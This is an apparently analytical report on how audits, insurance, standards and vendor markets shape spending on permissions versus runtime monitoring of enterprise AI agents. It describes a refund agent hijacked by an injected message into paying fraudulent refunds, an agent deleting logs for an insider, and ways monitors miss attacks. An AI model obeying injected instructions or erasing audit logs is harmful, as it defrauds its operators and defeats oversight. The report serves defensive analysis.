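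Mainstream accountants are moving toward certifying AI agents. In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The certification is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents cause fewer incidents.

### When audits reward only one task

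If auditors can measure permission reviews but not the quality of monitoring, staff may spend too much time on the reviews. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom make the general argument in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When tasks compete for a worker's time and the employer can measure some better than others, rewarding the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest.

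Suppose a security engineer has 10 hours a week, with p hours for permission reviews and m for monitoring. The yearly loss that the work prevents, in thousands of dollars, is:

V = 100√p + 100√m

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task helps less than the one before. The company does best if the engineer spends five hours on each task, which prevents losses of $447,000.

Now the company offers a bonus for a clean audit, and the audit tests only the permission reviews. Suppose the bonus leads the engineer to count progress on reviews w times as heavily as progress on monitoring. The engineer then chooses the hours that maximize w√p + √m, which means spending w² hours on reviews for each hour on monitoring:

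| Weight on reviews (w) | Hours on reviews | Hours on monitoring | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bonus) | 5 | 5 | $447,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | $424,000 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | $400,000 |

With the largest bonus, permission reviews improve and the audit goes well, but the company loses an extra $47,000 a year. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better with a weak reward for the measurable task, or none. They also suggest giving the two kinds of task to different people, so that a bonus for one can't take time from the other. The retailer could have one team manage permissions and another, with its own budget, monitor the agent.

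The result depends on the engineer's hours being fixed. If the largest bonus also made the engineer work 12.5 hours a week instead of 10, the company would still prevent $447,000 in losses but would have to pay for the extra time. The shift toward reviews would also do less damage if tighter permissions made each hour of monitoring more productive.

The distortion could also occur within monitoring. Auditors check that logs exist and that staff handle alerts on time. An engineer who wants a clean audit report therefore has good reason to close alerts quickly but little reason to look for attacks that raised no alert. The company could spend a lot on monitoring and still detect few attacks.

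No published study appears to have tested whether audits draw money or effort away from runtime oversight of AI agents. The model describes how this could happen but is not evidence that it does. Researchers could compare companies' spending before and after their first SOC 2 audit, or check whether spending on detection rises when auditors start staging attacks.

### What insurers ask and what they cover

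Insurers have a stronger reason than auditors to care whether controls work, because they pay when controls fail. On their application forms, they commonly ask whether a company requires a second proof of identity at login, limits administrator accounts, keeps backups, and runs software that detects attacks on its computers. These questions cover detection as well as access, but most are about whether a control exists rather than how well it works.

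*The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) explains that auditors and insurers also rely on companies to rate themselves. It describes a September and October 2026 survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders about the agents at their organizations, all of which had at least 2,500 employees. The survey's sponsor, RSA, is a security company that sells identity products. Of the leaders who were extremely confident that they could find every agent, 49% reported an incident involving one, compared with 17% of the least confident.

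RSA suggests that companies may have invested in controls after an incident and now feel safer, or that they are more confident than their controls justify. There are at least two other explanations. Companies that can find their agents are more likely to notice when one causes harm, while a company with no monitoring may truthfully report knowing of no incidents. Companies with more agents also reported more incidents, and may have more experience finding agents. An insurer that charged confident companies more could penalize those with the best monitoring. RSA's chief executive, Greg Nelson, advises insurers to ask for evidence instead of ratings, which makes sense under any of these explanations.

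Agents also don't fit well into existing cyber policies. Most assume that a specific security event, such as unauthorized access, causes the loss, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). An agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. In the refund attack, the retailer could at least show that an attacker sent a malicious message. If the agent had instead misread the returns policy and paid 400 customers who weren't entitled to refunds, there would have been no attacker or stolen credential.

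Most insurers are clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's interviews with executives and analysts. QBE, for example, still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures of a single model that affect many companies at once. They are also considering whether a costly decision by an agent that works as designed counts as a cyber event. Outside cyber insurance, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026.

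Specialist policies from Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL fill some of the gaps, covering risks such as false outputs, poor model performance or infringement of intellectual property. A retailer without such cover might have to bear the whole cost of its agent's mistaken refunds, which would give it a stronger reason to pay for runtime oversight.

Insurers can't yet determine from claims data which controls on agents work best. Claims Journal reports that there is little history of AI-driven losses, which makes these risks hard to price. Data on conventional attacks don't clearly show whether static permissions or runtime oversight works better. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' questionnaire answers with their claims. Secure system configuration was most strongly associated with fewer incidents, but controls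 on privileged accounts were also among the leading measures, as were logging and monitoring.

There is some evidence that certified companies have fewer losses. The UK government reports that organizations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme covers firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access and malware protection, but does not separately require monitoring for unusual behavior. A certificate built mainly on preventive controls may therefore be worth having, although companies that seek certification are probably more careful to begin with, which could explain much of the difference. The figure also does not show how much monitoring would add, or whether the same controls would prevent losses from agents.

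A company that makes a claim may also have to prove what caused its loss. Stevenson reports in *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident* that only 26% of respondents to Arkose Labs' February survey were very confident they could definitively prove an AI agent had caused a security or fraud incident. As with Arkose's question about budgets, some respondents may have been thinking of other people's agents, which are harder to trace than their own. The question also measures confidence, which was a poor guide to safety in RSA's survey. Even so, if insurers start to ask for proof that an agent caused a loss, companies will need detailed records of what their agents did. Such records would help the retailer explain 400 fraudulent refunds to its insurer, even if nobody had read the records in time to stop the payments.

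## What laws and standards drafts ask for

Auditors use criteria from standards bodies, and governments are now adding laws and guidance that apply to AI agents. These texts could push companies toward permissions, either by demanding them more than runtime oversight or by defining them precisely enough to buy and test while leaving oversight vague. Most of the texts published so far call for both, but they are far more precise about identity than about oversight.

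### The US identity project

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. They propose applying existing identity standards to agents. Three of these standards would each do a different job for the retailer:

- SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, so the payment system can verify that a call comes from the refund agent.
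- OAuth defines how systems issue the tokens that carry the agent's rights.
- SCIM automates the creation, updating and removal of accounts across systems, so staff can retire the agent everywhere at once.

OAuth 2.0 dates from 2012 and the current version of SCIM from 2015, so many products already support them.

The paper also covers runtime oversight, but mostly as record-keeping. Booth and colleagues want logs that link each action to the agent that took it, and ask how to make those logs tamper-proof. They also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, which could help a check detect that the instruction to pay 400 refunds came from a stranger's message. On human approval, they ask how to link the agent's identity to the approver's. A reliable link would prove who clicked "allow", but not whether that person understood the request.

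The paper lists 15 questions for the public, not counting general ones about how companies use agents. Eleven are about identification, authentication and authorization, two are about audit records, and two are about prompt injection. That balance is natural for an identity project and doesn't show what NIST thinks about agent security as a whole.

Some of the 11 also involve runtime oversight. Besides their question about least privilege for unpredictable agents, Booth and colleagues ask whether permissions, instead of being static, could change with the agent's context, for example when it combines data from several sources.

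The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a listing for a talk about the responses. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says a summary of the comments is available and invites more feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to write in place of "AI".) The project's status is still "Soliciting Comments", and NCCoE has not yet published its planned practice guide.

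NIST based its August post on these comments and on conversations with industry. The post covers five bad practices: sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting overly broad access, running agents under users' own accounts, and relying too much on human approval. The first four are about identity and access. NIST presents human approval mainly as a hazard, because it causes consent fatigue and gives the agent a way to ask people for their passwords.

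NIST points to existing or emerging protocols for most of the identity problems, but says that for human approval "standards may not exist to govern this challenge". People who respond to a paper about identity probably work on identity, so their comments may understate how much companies care about oversight.

NIST's publications since then have also focused mainly on identity. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that began with the August post.

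### Other US standards work

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls that US federal agencies use, through overlays. An overlay selects the controls that suit one kind of system and explains how to apply them. The catalog covers access, monitoring and incident response, so an overlay for agents could give engineers detailed instructions on all three.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a concept published in August 2025, lists separate overlays for single agents and for systems with several agents. When NIST last updated the page, on October 20, 2026, only the overlay for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications, had even a draft outline. Federal agencies that want to deploy agents therefore have to work out for themselves how the SP 800-53 controls apply.

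In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a separate request for information on securing agents. CAISI went beyond identity and asked, among other things, how to limit and monitor the environments in which agents run. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an unofficial guide, describes a wider federal program that supports industry-led agent standards, conducts research and consults interested groups. This work seems more likely than the identity project to produce a standard for runtime oversight, but a request for information doesn't give companies a standard to follow.

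NIST has also published an AI safety playbook that covers rogue agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticizes the playbook for leaving victims "dangerously exposed".

### Joint guidance from six agencies

On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced guidance on agents that it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies (CISA, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, but it covers runtime oversight in more detail than NIST's identity project does. It makes 16 recommendations on identity management and privileges, and 20 on monitoring, auditing and human approval. Counting recommendations is a crude measure, but the agencies clearly consider oversight important.

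The drafts warn against relying on static permissions, because fixed checks "often fail to capture the context of dynamic decision-making flows". They call for a central system that verifies an agent's identity and authorization at every request, and for rules that automatically reduce its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. The agencies recommend requiring a person's approval for any request to delete logs, and isolating agents so that they can't write to logs at all. The isolation is a provisioning-time control, and it alone would have prevented the agent from deleting the logs.

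They recommend that several agents approve any action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve it if the stakes are high. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs, and regular tests of whether an agent can get past its safeguards. They suggest rate limits to disrupt malicious workflows, which is roughly what the retailer needed when its agent paid 400 fraudulent refunds.

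But the agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent arguably doesn't qualify, because it reads strangers' messages and pays out money, so a retailer that took the advice literally might not use one.

The guidance is much more specific about identity than about monitoring. For calls between agents, the agencies specify mutual transport layer security, a protocol in which each side proves its identity with a certificate. An engineer can turn this on and test it the same day. For monitoring, the agencies recommend mechanisms that flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behavior, but they don't name a method or say how many differences a monitor may miss.

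They could hardly have done better, given the state of the field. They describe the relevant standards as immature and warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act can bind private companies, unlike the guidance above, and many of its demands on high-risk systems concern runtime oversight. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and offers it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Four articles matter most here:

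- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system operates.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it.
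- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep their own logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that it poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

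The Act is much less specific about permissions. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who try to alter how the system behaves. A company would probably need access controls to meet that requirement, but the article doesn't mention scoped identities or least privilege for agents.

These rules cover only some agents. High-risk stand-alone uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk. The retailer's refund agent would normally not be covered, even though it can lose $76,000 in an afternoon. If the retailer bought an agent to filter job applications, it would have to meet the deployer's duties, even if that agent could only sort documents into two folders. The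 Act classifies systems mainly by their effects on people's safety and rights, while a security team also worries about money and data.

The duties are also not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems. For AI in regulated products, they start on August 2, 2028.

Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. A company could therefore avoid the rules for a while by launching its hiring agent in November 2027. The exemption may not last long, because companies often give agents new models and tools, and a regulator might well consider either a significant design change.

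The EU AI Act sets few measurable requirements for oversight. Logs must be kept for at least six months, and two people generally have to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it sets no minimum detection rate or maximum time to stop the system. Regulators and courts may eventually define the word more precisely. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

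Article 14 recognizes that people tend to rely too much on automated systems, and it requires designs that help them stay aware of this tendency. Awareness may not help much, since the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed to fix most hidden defects despite a warning.

European standards bodies were supposed to turn these general duties into technical instructions. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The European Union gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason the rules have been harder to follow than expected. The delay leaves a company that wants to buy oversight for a hiring agent without an agreed specification. It affects standards for high-risk AI in general, so it doesn't prove that oversight is uniquely hard to standardize.

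The amendment also shows that AI agents are new to regulators. It creates codes for the kinds of AI that outside assessors are qualified to examine, and it puts agentic AI in a catch-all category for "other emerging AI technologies".

### OWASP's risks and Singapore's framework

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Controls set up in advance directly address four of the ten risks: abuse of identity and privileges, compromised components from suppliers, unexpected code execution, and insecure communication between agents. The other six depend more on what happens while the agent works: hijacked goals, misuse of tools, poisoned memory, failures that spread between agents, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents.

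This division is rough, since tighter permissions reduce the damage from nearly all ten. Still, the 400 fraudulent refunds involved both a hijacked goal and misuse of a tool, and the retailer's permissions stopped neither. OWASP also recommends "least agency", giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. A company applies this rule before launch, but can do so by requiring human approval for more of the agent's actions at runtime.

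Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that, before launch, companies limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy, and test how it behaves. It also recommends that they decide when a person must approve an action, such as before an irreversible payment, then introduce the agent gradually and keep monitoring it.

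Singapore's framework also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight works. The retailer could run one by mixing false refund requests with the genuine ones sent to staff for approval, much as Anthropic's research vendor inserted dangerous commands into a coding study. The framework doesn't specify what share of the false requests staff should catch.

| Text | Legal force | Demands before the agent runs | Demands while it runs | Measure of adequate oversight |
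|---|---|---|---|---|
| US concept paper on agent identity | None | Separate identities, scoped tokens, clear delegation | Traceable logs, approvals linked to a person | None |
| US control overlays for agents | Would adapt controls that federal agencies use | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet |
| Joint guidance from six agencies | None | Registry, least privilege, isolation | Checks at every request, anomaly detection, approval of high-impact actions | None |
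| EU AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | General cybersecurity duty | Logs, means to override and stop, monitoring by deployers | No detection rate or stopping time; logs last six months |
| OWASP's list | None | Least privilege, least agency, sandboxes | Monitoring of behavior, approval of risky actions | None |
| Singapore's framework | None | Limits on tools, data and autonomy; testing | Approval points, monitoring, audits of human oversight | None |

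### Why identity is easier to specify

Oversight gets at least as much attention as permissions from the six agencies, and more in the EU AI Act, so the table doesn't support the claim that official texts favor permissions in what they require. It is more plausible that only the identity requirements come with technical specifications that a company can put in a contract. For example, the retailer can require a supplier to support OAuth and then test whether its product does, which it can't do with "effective oversight".

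Work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, fits this claim. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco. OAuth and workload identity each have an established working group, while the traceability of agents' actions came up in a "Birds of a Feather" session, which engineers typically hold to decide whether a subject should have a working group.

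Standards for permissions are generally more mature than standards for oversight, but some specifications already help with runtime enforcement. NIST's August post mentions AuthZen, a standard way for one program to request a decision from another on whether to allow an action. The retailer's gateway could use it to send the agent's identity, the proposed refund and some context to a policy engine from any supplier, and get back a yes or no. AuthZen standardizes the form of the request and the response, but the retailer decides whether the engine should refuse the 21st refund in an hour.

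Work on agent identity isn't finished either. NIST says work on linking consumers' agents to their users is in its early phases, and the NCCoE project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources for now. At the IETF meeting, engineers were still discussing how a program's identity differs from that of one running copy of it. If the refund agent starts a helper to search old orders, it isn't obvious what information about the helper the order system needs. Flanagan points out that knowing which software made a request reveals very little about whether to allow it.

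These texts also don't define how narrow permissions must be to meet "least privilege", or how well oversight must work to be "effective". Staff can still read a list of permissions and debate each one, but they can't learn a monitor's miss rate by reading its settings.

Better traceability standards would also put privacy at risk. Flanagan worries that detailed records of delegated tasks could reveal what people were trying to do as well as what they did. For example, the record of a flight search might reveal the user's medical condition and a job interview they were hiding from their current employer. Services that shared such records could link one person's activities across many sites. A standard that tried to prevent this would have to limit what some monitors can see, which might make them worse at detecting misuse.

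### What this does to spending

Ready specifications for identity don't necessarily increase its share of spending, because they also make it cheaper. Suppose the retailer can set up scoped identities for $20,000, since its existing software supports the standards. Monitoring costs $100,000, because its engineers have to design the rules and tests themselves. Identity takes 17% of the money if the retailer does both, and 100% if it puts off monitoring until a standard arrives. The same gap in standards could therefore lead companies to spend mostly on monitoring or mostly on identity, depending on whether they wait.

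There are some reasons to expect companies to delay spending on oversight. The EU's postponement gives those with high-risk agents another 16 months before they have to show that someone can oversee a stand-alone system. NCCoE's planned guide could also encourage delay, since it will describe a working identity system built from commercially available products, and no comparable guide to oversight seems close. However, few respondents in VentureBeat's June survey were considering an agent identity product, so mature standards haven't yet caused a rush to buy one.

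Researchers could use the EU's staggered deadlines to test whether legal demands drive spending on runtime oversight. Companies with stand-alone high-risk systems have to comply eight months before companies whose AI is part of a regulated product. If legal demands do drive spending, it should rise first among companies that use agents for hiring or credit decisions, and later among makers of medical devices. Researchers would need to start collecting budgets well before December 2027, because companies often spend ahead of a deadline they expect.

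## How agent security products are sold and bought

Before the retailer can buy a control for its refund agent, someone needs the money and the authority to spend it. Many companies haven't settled who that is. *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) summarizes answers from more than 300 security professionals. Fewer than half said that the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at their organization. One in eight said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organization hadn't decided.

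Respondents in the undecided group were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to have no dedicated control for any AI asset. The group is small, perhaps 40 people, and a company with few AI projects may have little reason to name an owner or buy controls. Accountability doesn't guarantee a budget. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that CISOs could take the blame for AI incidents they can't prevent.

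Three teams at the retailer could plausibly pay for agent security, and each would probably buy something different. The identity team could extend the system that manages staff accounts, since identity companies such as SailPoint and Saviynt now cover agents too. The security operations team could add agent monitoring to the software it already uses for laptops and networks. The engineers who built the agent could turn on the checks that come with their model or cloud service. The retailer already has contracts with all these suppliers, so it can avoid much of the legal and security review that a new supplier would need.

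Existing suppliers seem to have an advantage. Zeltser's respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by features from AI and cloud providers, controls they had built themselves, and finally products made specifically for AI security. But this advantage doesn't clearly favor permissions, because companies have existing suppliers of monitoring as well as of identity management. Respondents most often named agent identities and the data that flows through a running agent as their biggest worries, yet both were among the assets least likely to have dedicated controls.

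### What the price depends on

Vendors can charge by the identity, by the user or by the action, and each method gives customers different incentives. Imagine a company with 2,000 employees and 50 agents that take 1,000,000 actions a day. At some invented prices, its monthly bill would be:

| Price | Monthly bill | What raises the bill |
|---|---|---|
| $10 per agent identity | $500 | Giving more agents their own identities |
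| $5 per employee | $10,000 | Hiring staff |
| $0.0001 per checked action | $3,000 | Busier agents, or checking more of what they do |

If the vendor charges by identity, the company could cut its bill from $500 to $100 by having the 50 agents share ten identities, but it would then face all the drawbacks of shared credentials. The contract also has to specify whether an agent that exists for only a minute counts as an identity.

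If the vendor charges for each action it checks, checking only the riskiest 1% would cut the bill to $30, but checking so few is safe only if permissions prevent the other 99% from doing harm. The bill is also hard to predict, because an agent stuck in a loop could trigger thousands of charges overnight. Charging per employee avoids both problems, but a company with one agent then pays as much as a company with 500 agents and the same number of employees.

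Some runtime products can pay for themselves in other ways. Palo Alto Networks (2026), a large security company, advertises the AI gateway it acquired with the startup Portkey as a way to prevent runaway model costs and stop malicious behavior. An engineering team might buy such a gateway to reduce its model bill, and would get some oversight too.

None of these prices depends on how many harmful actions the product catches. A vendor whose monitor misses half of them earns as much as one whose monitor misses a tenth, as long as the customer renews.

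### What a trial can show

The retailer can test a permission product in an afternoon. Staff give the refund agent its three permissions, then try to look up an order, edit an account, refund $200 and refund $201. The lookup and the $200 refund should go through, and the other two requests should fail. Staff can then revoke the credential and check that the agent can no longer do anything. The trial shows whether the product enforces the permissions, but not whether the retailer chose the right ones.

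A monitor is much harder to try out. If the agent pays 1,000 refunds a day and 10 in a million are harmful, a 30-day trial will include 0.3 harmful refunds on average, and there is a 74% chance that it will include none. To distinguish a monitor that catches 90% of harmful refunds from one that catches 50%, the retailer might need about 20 of them, which would take more than five years. The retailer would also have to learn about the harmful refunds that both monitors missed.

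False alarms appear much sooner. Over the same 30,000 refunds, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would raise about 150, and one with a rate of 0.1% about 30. A buyer who relies on an ordinary trial is therefore likely to choose the monitor that raises fewer alarms, even if it misses more attacks. A product that never raised an alarm would look perfect in about three trials out of four. This gives vendors a reason to make their monitors less sensitive.

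The retailer could stage attacks during the trial, as an auditor might, and software makes this easier. Dreadnode, which CrowdStrike agreed to buy in November, sells a product that tries more than 100 known attack methods on models and agents (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). However, vendors can tune their monitors to catch well-known methods, so a good result is weaker evidence that a monitor will catch new ones.

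Buyers learn little from a sales demonstration. Zeltser, who maintains a catalog of AI security products with Sounil Yu, warns that "the same demo can support multiple pitches" and that similar products differ more in operation than in demonstrations. Some products sold as "AI security" use AI to protect ordinary laptops or networks but don't protect AI itself. Zeltser suggests asking which AI asset a product protects, whether the company already owns the same capability, and which features are available now. The last question matters because announcements often describe future products. Palo Alto Networks warns in its announcement about Portkey that unreleased features "may not be delivered when expected or at all".

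NSS Labs' *AI security beyond the model* finds that most organizations lack a reliable way to evaluate vendors' claims, and offers questions for buyers to ask. NSS Labs developed the paper with F5, AWS and Microsoft, so the advice comes partly from companies that sell security products.

### Lemons and silver bullets

The economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Anderson and Moore retell his example in *The Economics of Information Security*. A town has 50 good used cars, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average value of $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car for that. Soon only lemons are for sale, and the price falls to about $1,000.

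Ross Anderson applied the argument to software. Customers can't tell how secure a program is, so they won't pay more for a secure one, and vendors have little reason to invest in security. Securosis' *FireStarter* applies the same argument to security products, using antivirus software as the example.

Vendors of good agent monitors could be driven out of the market if buyers can't tell good monitors from poor ones. Suppose a good monitor saves a retailer $60,000 a year and costs the vendor $45,000 to provide, while a poor one saves $20,000 and costs $15,000. If half of the monitors on sale are good and the retailer can't tell which, it will pay at most the average saving of $40,000. Vendors of good monitors would lose money at that price and leave the market. They could stay only if at least 62.5% of the monitors on sale were good, since the average saving would then reach $45,000.

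Permission products mostly avoid this problem because buyers can test them before they pay. Companies might therefore spend too little on monitoring even if they had no preference for permissions.

One weakness of the analogy is that used-car sellers know what they are selling. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argues that sellers of security often know no more than buyers do. Grigg writes that "we can kick a gate but not an alarm", meaning that the owner of a burglar alarm can check that it switches on and beeps, but not whether it will stop a burglar who is looking for its gaps. Anderson and Moore also accept that vendors often don't know how secure their software is. A vendor that doesn't know its monitor is good has no special reason to leave the market when prices are low.

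Grigg expects buyers who lack information to copy one another and settle on a common set of "best practices", whether or not these work. Grigg also quotes Anderson's observation that managers often knowingly buy inferior products from well-known suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong.

Leichter (2007), in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, objects to the comparison with used cars. Each used car is unique, but many customers buy the same security product, so they could share their experiences and learn which products work. This is a good objection for antivirus software but a weaker one for agent monitors, because each company has different agents and rules. Customers also have to discover what a monitor missed before they can tell anyone else.

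Akerlof expected guarantees, brand names and certificates to help buyers, but certificates can also mislead them. Anderson and Moore cite research by Edelman in which about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those with a certificate from one large vendor. Dubious sites had more reason to buy one. A guarantee to cover some of the losses from missed attacks might work better, since it would cost a vendor more to offer if its monitor were poor.

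### When the agent's supplier also oversees it

In VentureBeat's June survey, 82% of respondents named a model or cloud provider's built-in controls as their main layer of agent security. In VentureBeat's later report, that share was 92%. OpenAI's guardrails were the most common in June, in use at 51% of the companies, while products from security specialists were each in the low single digits. The figure for OpenAI's controls was 26% in an earlier wave in April and May, but VentureBeat had worded the question differently. The specialists were far behind in that wave too.

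These figures count the products companies use, not how much they spend on them. Guardrails typically check a model's inputs and outputs while it runs, so many respondents have at least a basic form of runtime oversight, though it may have little information about the agent's task. The figures therefore aren't evidence that companies choose permissions over oversight.

Customers report high satisfaction with these products, averaging 4.2 out of 5 among the 82 people who answered the question. VentureBeat calls this "a false comfort in the making" because more than half of the companies had experienced an incident or near-miss. Satisfaction probably reflects convenience more than protection. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) discusses a study by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its controls equally effective, regardless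 of how many incidents it had experienced. In VentureBeat's later report, companies that had experienced incidents rated their tools higher than the others did. Some may have given a tool a high rating because it caught a near-miss.

Fifty-nine percent of respondents planned to add or change products within a year. A company can like its current product and still add another, though VentureBeat sees a contradiction between these plans and the reported satisfaction. Many respondents were considering the same providers again, with OpenAI on 34% of lists, Google on 30% and Anthropic on 29%.

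About 42% of companies that had been through an incident or near-miss planned to buy within 90 days, compared with 14% of the rest. The percentages imply roughly 24 of 57 companies and seven of 50, a gap too large to attribute to chance alone if the samples were random. Another possible explanation is that companies with many agents may be more likely both to have incidents and to need new tools. Incidents didn't seem to increase demand for identity products. Even among companies that shared credentials and had experienced an incident, only about one in ten were considering them.

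One advantage of buying oversight from the agent's supplier is that the supplier can examine the messages and reasoning behind an action, which a separate gateway may never receive. If the supplier runs the same check for thousands of customers, it can also learn from attacks that any one of them would rarely experience. OpenAI's guidance for enterprises recommends both limits on access and ways to review or stop high-risk activity.

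A supplier that sells both the model and the checks on it has different interests from its customers. It usually earns more when agents do more work, so false alarms reduce its revenue, while the customer bears most of the loss from a missed attack. Evidence that its model often misbehaves could also hurt sales. These incentives don't prove that suppliers make their checks too lenient. A supplier could lose many customers after a serious incident, and Anthropic has published the 17% miss rate of its own checker.

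The agent and its monitor may also share weaknesses. If hidden instructions fool the agent in 10% of attacks and an unrelated monitor misses 10% of those, 1% of attacks succeed. If the monitor uses the same model and misses every attack that fools the agent, 10% succeed.

Bundling can also make it harder to change suppliers. Anderson and Moore argue that companies building a platform often neglect security while they compete for customers, then add too much of it later to lock those customers in. Agent suppliers have instead offered security controls early, but customers can still be locked in if they have to write their rules in a format that only one supplier accepts.

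A company that uses agents from several suppliers may need a security product that works across all of them, but even an independent product depends on those suppliers. F5, which manages and secures network traffic, is buying the agent security company Zenity. F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, says Zenity can enforce rules only "to the extent of its integrations" (Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*). A supplier that also sold its own monitor could limit what Zenity's product does on the supplier's platform.

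### What security companies are buying

Recent acquisitions give some indication of what security companies expect to sell:

| Buyer | Company | Announced | Main business | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | CyberArk | July 2025 | Identity and powerful accounts | About $25 billion |
| Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | April 2026 | AI gateway | Not given in its closing announcement |
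| SailPoint | Entro | June 2026 | Identities of software and agents | $200 million (reported) |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler | November 2026 | Tracing and evaluating agents | $400 million (reported) |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | November 2026 | Attack tests before launch | $95 million (reported) |
| F5 | Zenity | December 2026 | Monitoring and limiting agents | About $700 million |

Palo Alto Networks gave the CyberArk figure when it announced the deal, and F5 gave the Zenity figure. The Wall Street Journal reported the prices for Fiddler and Dreadnode, and *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the price for Entro.

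CyberArk sold for far more than the other companies combined, but it was an established company with about $1 billion in annual revenue, much of it from controlling human administrators' accounts. Its price is therefore weak evidence that buyers prefer permissions. Among the startups, Zenity and Fiddler each sold for more than Entro. These prices don't suggest that buyers prefer identity products, though three startups are too few to establish a pattern.

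A single large deal can also change the totals. CrowdStrike has agreed to buy the network security company Zscaler for $43.9 billion, Otto reports. Zscaler's products both control which applications staff can reach and inspect traffic. The deal would put either runtime protection or access control well ahead, depending on which category it is counted in.

Other evidence suggests strong interest in runtime products. Portkey was processing trillions of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, each month when Palo Alto Networks announced it was buying the company. Gartner expects spending on AI gateways to grow by about 70% in 2027. Fortinet, another large security company, bought the AI security startup Virtue AI in August (Kerravala, 2026, *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*). The largest group in Zeltser's catalog is more than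 100 products that protect or monitor the data flowing through running AI systems, and the second largest is agent identity. Vendors are willing to build and buy runtime products, but few specialists have many customers yet in VentureBeat's surveys.

Responding to AI incidents and recovering from them is a part of runtime oversight that has attracted much less investment. Fewer than a dozen products in the catalog help companies do either. Zeltser advises companies to rely on their own staff and existing recovery tools for this work.

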